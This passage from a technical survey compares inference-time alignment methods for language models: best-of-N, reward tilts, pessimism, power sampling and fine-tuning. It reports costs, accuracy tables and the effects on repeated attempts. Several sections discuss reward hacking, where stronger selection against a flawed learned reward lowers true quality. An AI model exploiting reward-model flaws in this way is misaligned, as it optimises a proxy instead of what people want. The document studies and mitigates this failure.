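where κ is the strength of the penalty and ν is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program estimates ν from a pool of candidates and then applies rejection sampling. More candidates only bring the output closer to this fixed target, so beyond a certain N the guarantee no longer weakens as N grows. On the menu with the flawed D, the pessimistic target has a true quality of 1.2 for any κ from 0.25 to 0.75, against at most 0.89 for the exponential tilt. (That it is constant over the range is a coincidence of the numbers.)

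The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics problems. Best-of-N uses 8,192 candidates, and pessimism uses the best κ with the same limit.

| Reward model (parameters) | Pessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |

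Across three tasks and these four reward models, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, though many differences were within the margin of error. The comparison is also biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned κ but not N. Pessimism helps most clearly when the reward model is weak and N is very large.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the chance that an answer beats one from the base model. They prove that a well-tuned N is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor, but too large an N still leads to reward hacking. They propose picking uniformly at random from the top N/M candidates by learned reward. This approximates sampling from the base model's top 1/M of answers, so increasing N no longer adds risk, but M still needs tuning. *From Curiosity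 to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each answer's reward, which penalises answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs. In its tests, quality kept rising with N in cases where it rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-N.

### Sweeping λ on a stored pool

All these methods leave a setting to tune, and the user can tune λ without generating new text for each value:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will face, and draw K candidates for each from the base model.
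2. Score every candidate with the learned reward r and with a trusted measure t, such as human grades or hidden tests, that played no part in training the reward model.
3. For each λ on a grid, weight each candidate by exp(λ·r) and compute the weighted average of t for each prompt. Then average over prompts.
4. Record the ESS for each prompt at each λ.
5. Choose the λ where the average of t peaks, or a smaller one if the difference is within the noise.
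6. Check the choice on prompts that played no part in it, using the sampler that will run in practice.

If the candidates come from another proposal, each weight is also multiplied by a(x)/q(x). Error bars come from resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt are related. The held-out check matters because the highest point of a noisy curve is usually an overestimate. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points on the six combinations with bad top answers, and by 0.85 points across all 65 combinations.

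*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a similar sweep on validation data and keeps the best λ before reward hacking begins. It chose 0.5 for a decoder that scores partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones, and 1.5 for another decoder. It explains that rewards for partial answers are noisier, so λ needs a new sweep whenever the sampler or the reward model changes.

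One λ may not suit every goal. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four strengths of soft best-of-75 on robot control, and no single value was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding rule violations. A λ that is best on average can also be past the turning point for some prompts.

### When the sweep becomes unreliable

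For soft best-of-K, the weighted average in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of quality at any λ, because the sampler picks from its K candidates with exactly those weights. For exact rejection or QRS, the average is an approximation that gets worse as λ grows. These samplers keep drawing, so they can reach high-reward texts that are not in the pool, and the reward model may be most wrong on those texts.

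As λ grows, the ESS falls and the sweep turns into best-of-K. With a tilt on percentiles, the ESS is about 2K/λ for large λ, so a pool of 100 is equivalent to about 20 equally weighted candidates at λ = 10 and 4 at λ = 50. With raw rewards, the ESS can collapse much sooner. Once it is close to 1, the curve flattens even if quality under the true target keeps changing, so the flattening is not evidence that stronger tilts are safe. If quality is still rising when the ESS becomes small, it is better to enlarge the pool or stop at that λ than to extrapolate.

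A high ESS does not prove that the sweep is right either, because the pool may have missed D. For a pool of five A's, three B's and two C's, the ESS at λ = log 2 is 7.4 out of 10, but the estimated quality is 1.16 instead of 0.86. At λ = 3 the estimate is 1.92 and the true value is 0.27, so the sweep would select the strongest tilt available. Averaging over many prompts helps if some of their pools contain flawed answers like D. If such answers are too rare to appear in the pools, the user needs larger pools or a second proposal, as when estimating Z.

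## Sampling or fine-tuning

After fixing the target and its tilt strength, a user can either sample, which takes extra draws for every output, or fine-tune, which takes a lot of computation once and then about one draw per output. The choice depends on how many outputs the user needs, how far the target is from the base model, how often it changes, whether a single bad output matters, how long people can wait, and whether the user can change the network's parameters.

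### When training repays itself

For the "amazing" task, Kim and colleagues used 800,000 training draws to fit a proposal that cut the mean number of draws per output from 435 to 2.4. Each output then takes 432.6 fewer draws, so training first reduces the total number of draws after 800,000/432.6 ≈ 1,850 outputs. Producing 500 texts takes 217,500 draws by filtering the base model and 801,200 by training first. For 10,000 texts, the totals are 4.35 million and 824,000.

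In general, training breaks even after c·T/(d₀ − d₁) outputs, where T is the number of training draws, d₀ and d₁ are the mean draws per output before and after training, and c is the computation per training draw, measured in ordinary draws. The figure of 1,850 assumes c is 1, which ignores the gradient steps that update the parameters. If c is 3, the break-even point is about 5,500 outputs, and every discarded training run raises it further.

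The two routes produce slightly different texts, because the fitted proposal's filtered texts are still 0.633 nats from the target. Correcting them with importance weights barely changes how many outputs are needed before training saves draws overall. Even if each output took 20 draws instead of 2.4, that number would be about 1,930. In the story-ending task, training uses 1.5 million draws and reduces the draws per story from 200 to 3.3, so it saves draws overall after about 7,600 stories.

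The choice between sampling and fine-tuning depends mostly on the KL divergence between the target and the base model. The table assumes a hard constraint, 800,000 training draws, and a trained model that needs one draw per output.

| KL(p‖a), nats | Draws per output when filtering | Outputs needed to repay training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 470,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 42,000 |
| 6 | 403 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 36 |

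At 1 nat, few users would train a model to save two draws. The bottom row makes training look better than it is, because at 10 nats the first 800,000 draws from the base model contain only about 36 valid texts to learn from.

### Changing rules, waiting time and access

All of this assumes the rule stays the same. Getting 100 texts for each of 50 keywords as rare as "amazing" takes about 2.2 million draws with filtering, while training 50 proposals takes 40 million. A prompted proposal needs no training and may be the better compromise if less varied texts are acceptable.

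A new prompt may not require new training if the rule is unchanged. Kruszewski and colleagues trained one network on about 10,000 theorems, using roughly 100,000 generated proofs in total. Although each theorem has its own target distribution, the training also raised the success rate on 200 theorems the network had never seen.

Filtering takes more computation but not necessarily more time, because the draws can run in parallel. A batch of 2,000 base-model draws contains an "amazing" text 99% of the time, as does a batch of nine from the fitted proposal. A server that can run nine draws at once per request but not 2,000 needs the trained proposal. Markov chains that rewrite part of the current text are harder to parallelize, because each step starts from the previous one's result.

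Fine-tuning requires access to the network's parameters or a provider that offers training. Filtering the base model's outputs requires only texts sampled from it, and so does soft best-of-N with the base model as proposal. Using a different proposal also requires the base model's probability for each text. The stepwise methods require a way to continue any unfinished text, and some also require next-token probabilities.

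A count of draws leaves out the resources that training requires and the problems it can introduce. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that training on human preferences takes far more compute, data and time than simple fine-tuning, and brings surprises such as a bias in the length of answers. Lambert still considers it hard to do without when absolute performance matters.

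### What only a filter can rule out

The softmax never gives a token zero probability, so fine-tuning can't rule out any text that the base model can write. Kim and colleagues point out that this holds for any training method. Training can make a forbidden text very rare, but a model that breaks a rule once in a million outputs will still break it about ten times in ten million.

A filter removes every draw that violates the requirement, and after good training it discards very few, one in a million in the same example. A strict requirement is therefore a reason to add a filter to a fine-tuned model rather than to avoid fine-tuning. The fitted proposals in these experiments still needed a filter, because 58% of the draws for "amazing" and 69% of the stories failed the check.

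Reinforcement learning, which trains a network on rewards for its own outputs, has a slightly different target from filtering. With a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty, it minimises KL(q‖p) for the tilted target p(x) ∝ a(x)·exp(λ·r(x)), where a is the base model and r(x) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this target approaches the filtered distribution as λ grows. At any finite λ, the target still gives failing texts some probability. If the base model passes 5% of the time and λ = 5, about 11% of outputs fail even after perfect training.

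### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal divergence

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the early reference for comparing sampling with fine-tuning. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against learned reward models. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-N did, both to raise the gold score and to eventually lower it. At a given learned score, the two methods had similar gold scores. Adding a KL penalty during training raised the learned score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

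The identity for reward tilts given in the first section explains part of this. Suppose a trained model c and the tilted target p have the same KL divergence from the base model. Subtracting their penalised objectives leaves

λ·(mean reward under p − mean reward under c) = KL(c‖p).

At equal divergence from the base model, no trained model can have a higher mean learned reward than the tilt, and the gap in reward measures how far the trained model is from the tilt. Best-of-N comes close to this limit. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a tilt that is K nats from the base model raises the mean reward by σ√(2K). Best-of-16 is 1.84 nats from the base model and raises the mean reward by 1.77σ, compared with a limit of 1.92σ at that divergence.

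More recent work adds the amount of preference data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study an idealised model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. The optimiser learns about these rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of responses. If each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability s, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

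σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2sM))).

The second term comes from counting the relevant responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2sM of which are relevant to the prompt, and the highest of n normal rewards is about σ√(2·log n) above average. Divergence beyond log(1 + 2sM), from either training or selection, cannot raise true quality.

The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the results, both for best-of-N and for tilting. If each comparison helped only with its own prompt, s would be 1/1,000 and the limit would be 6.4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about 1,600 candidates. Flaws in a real reward model can make true quality start to fall far sooner. The experiments don't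 include reinforcement learning, so they support the shape of the curve but don't replicate the 2022 comparison.

To reach a divergence of K nats from the base model, best-of-N needs about exp(K + 1) candidates for every answer, or about 60,000 at 10 nats. A trained model reaches the same divergence with one draw per answer. For targets that far away, best-of-N's efficiency per nat doesn't make up for the number of candidates it needs.

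### Sampling from a power of the base model

A tilt doesn't need a separate reward model. Setting the reward to log a(x), the base model's own log probability for the whole text, gives a target proportional to a(x)^(1+λ). On the four-response menu, λ = 3 gives A 88% of the probability and D about 0.01%. The hope is that a model's most probable answers to a hard question are correct more often than its average ones.

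Lowering the temperature doesn't sample from this target, because it raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales at each step. Suppose a model opens with "a" 40% of the time and then always ends the same way, and opens with "b" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three endings. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling makes "a" the opening 57% of the time, while squaring and rescaling the next-token probabilities at each step makes it the opening only 31% of the time.

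Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the fourth power of the model's distribution with Metropolis–Hastings. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4, then tries ten times to revise the text before adding the next block. On each try, it picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by the usual ratio. They compare this method with a network trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against the average of a group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500) and 164 programming problems (HumanEval).

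| Model | Task | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

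For the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on the subject GRPO was trained on and beats it on programming. That is a strong result for a method that uses no training or reward. The 60-point gap on Phi-3.5-mini deserves less weight because the trained model scored below its base model. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, also produces much of the gain, including 19 of the 25 points in the first row.

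Because the sampler repeatedly regenerates long endings, the number of tokens it generates grows with the square of the answer's length. With these settings, it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as a single draw for an answer of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, and 40 times as many at the limit of 3,072 tokens. In *PreSTO*, Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026) tested a newer model on programming problems and measured waiting times 6.5, 12.2 and 18.4 times that of a single low-temperature draw for 10, 20 and 30 revisions per block. Their method generates several possible future revisions in one batch, which gives a median speedup of 1.71 times without changing the chain's behaviour.

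*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves more computation by giving up exactness. Its method revises only blocks in which the model was uncertain about some token. One version regenerates text only within the current block, so the number of generated tokens grows in proportion to output length. The best speedup was 12.6 times, and accuracy matched or beat the competing methods in five of nine settings. The acceptance ratio leaves out a correction for how the method chooses positions, so the chain does not target exactly the right distribution.

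### Do these samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that they don't, and that the gains come from picking likely texts. The paper examines three kinds of sampler.

In the Metropolis–Hastings chains, the current and proposed texts differ by tens of nats in log probability, so at high powers acceptance depends almost entirely on which text is more likely under the base model. Over 400 steps, the chains behaved much like a hill climber that accepts only more likely texts, and they stagnated more as the power rose. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a correct chain with a sharply peaked target would also move mostly toward more likely texts.

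The evidence on sequential Monte Carlo is stronger. The sampler extended 64 partial texts together and checked every 64 tokens whether to copy those with large weights. The effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 between checks, and by the end all the surviving texts descended from six distinct openings. Their log probabilities stayed in a narrow range that barely changed when the power rose from 1.5 to 4, although samples from the true targets would have become more probable. The critical-budget theorem suggests that the sampler would struggle here, because 64 candidates cover only log 64 = 4.2 nats.

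A third sampler estimates the value of each unfinished text by averaging over trial completions. The terms differ by hundreds of nats, so the single most likely completion determines the average.

If selection is what matters, a simple selection rule should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues drew 16 low-temperature answers and kept the one with the highest average log probability per token. A second baseline kept the four most likely partial answers every 64 tokens and copied them to refill the set. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

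| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| One low-temperature draw | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-16 with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned towards the power target | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

With copying, the selection rule came within a point of sequential Monte Carlo on all three models. On GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the copying rule did worse than sequential Monte Carlo, and plain best-of-16 did better by 0.3 to 0.7 points, or about one question. The table has no row for Karan and Du's chain, so these accuracies are direct evidence only about sequential Monte Carlo.

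The last row is Power-RLOO, the fine-tuned alternative. It trains a copy q of the model to minimise the mean of log q(x) − 4·log a(x) over texts sampled from q, which equals KL(q‖p) − log Z for the power target p. Since log Z is constant for each prompt, the divergence falls by the same amount as this quantity, whereas the chains have no equivalent measure of progress. Training starts from low-temperature sampling, so the network only has to learn the difference between that and the target.

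The results depend heavily on the model. Fine-tuning the instruct model beat every other method on both tasks, scoring 41.0% on GPQA against 36.5% for best-of-16. On Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuning beat a single low-temperature draw by only two points on MATH500. With the Qwen base model, training collapsed to very short answers. Every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so raising that probability to a power favours short texts. Talwar and colleagues think the instruct model avoided this collapse because its earlier training had already established suitable answer lengths. The inference-time samplers avoided it because they did not converge. In this case, sampling the target distribution more accurately makes the output worse, so the target itself has to change.

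Some of the failures that Talwar and colleagues describe may be repairable. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a bias in how earlier samplers handle answers that end early. They regenerate text only up to the current answer's length, so a revision can shorten an answer but never lengthen it. In the paper's toy example, texts have at most two tokens, and each token is one of two equally likely options, one of which ends the text. The target for power 2 gives the one-token text a probability of 2/3. The biased sampler ends up at a total variation distance of 1/2 from this target however long it runs, while a corrected version converges to it. The paper's full method also runs several chains at different powers and lets them swap texts. It outscored networks trained with reinforcement learning in nearly all of the paper's tests.

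Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, change where the chain cuts the text. A random cut usually lands in the middle of a calculation, so the chain rewrites details. They favour positions where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, which often mark a choice of approach, and the acceptance ratio corrects for this preference. With the same number of tokens, their method scored higher than best-of-N in most settings across five models and four tasks. This is direct evidence against the claim that selection alone is enough. However, the higher accuracy could come from a better search for likely texts, so it doesn't show that the chain is close to its target.

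### One answer or many attempts

Training also changes how much a user gains from repeated attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k attempts proves a theorem. The GRPO-trained model was far ahead at k = 1, but the base model had overtaken it by k = 16.

They argue that the cause is the order of the arguments in the divergence. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖p), which heavily penalises writing texts outside the target but only lightly penalises missing texts inside it. If the target contains two equally likely proofs and the network writes only one of them, KL(q‖p) is just log 2 = 0.69, while KL(p‖q) is infinite. They trained networks with a family of divergences that ranges between the two. Networks trained near the KL(q‖p) end matched reinforcement learning on single attempts and usually solved more theorems in 256 attempts. A network trained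 near the other end solved the most theorems in 256 attempts and still beat the base model on single attempts.

After GRPO, the network easily proved many theorems that the base model proved only sometimes, but it no longer proved others of the same difficulty in 256 attempts. The network trained for coverage improved on fewer theorems but lost only three. On one theorem, the GRPO network wrote 16 identical proofs. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter network and one proof language.

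Suppose the base model proves half of a set of theorems 30% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. With one attempt per theorem, the trained network proves 45% and the base model 17.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model proves nearly all of them and the trained network about 61%. Someone who can check answers and make many attempts should therefore be wary of a network trained only to get its first answer right. Karan and Du likewise found that power sampling beat GRPO whenever they allowed more than one attempt on MATH500.

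### How many samples a training run is worth

In that experiment, one trained attempt is worth at most about 16 base-model attempts when a checker is available. The crossing at k = 16 means that 16 base-model attempts prove at least as many theorems as 16 trained ones, and therefore more than one trained attempt.

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling takes about as much computation as one pass of GRPO training with eight answers per question, if the training set is as large as the test set. But power sampling needs extra computation for every new question. Their training set has 7,500 problems, and GRPO typically generates 16 answers for each, or 120,000 answers per pass. Power sampling takes 7.84 extra draws per question, so it matches the sampling in one training pass after about 15,300 questions, not counting the gradient steps in training.

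*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares sampling with reinforcement learning for image generators. On 398 prompts, one image from a model trained with reinforcement learning was correct 68.0% of the time, against 41.2% for the base model. The base model matched the trained model at 7.5 images per prompt when paired with a selector that always recognized a correct image. With a selector that a real service could run, best-of-16 reached 58.8% and best-of-32 only 60.3%, because the selector often missed correct images among the samples.

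The choice of judge could reverse the result. The trained model was 10.8 points ahead of best-of-16 under an automatic judge similar to the training reward, 0.5 points behind under a judge similar to the picker, and 5.5 points ahead when people judged. A comparison between a fine-tuned language model and a sampler could have the same bias if a single reward model grades both.

Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds of computation per prompt and the trained model took 1.75, so the trained model would need to answer about 134,000 prompts to save 1,000 GPU-hours. The training run reportedly took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so saving as much computation as it used would take about twice as many prompts. With a newer training method that needs about 90 hours on a faster chip, the number of prompts would fall to about 36,000.

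These averages combine prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, with prompts that don't. For prompts without a position, a person could find a correct image among three from the base model about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts with a position, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the base model missed in 128 tries. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved ten of them, and Bhatnagar found no correct image for the other ten.
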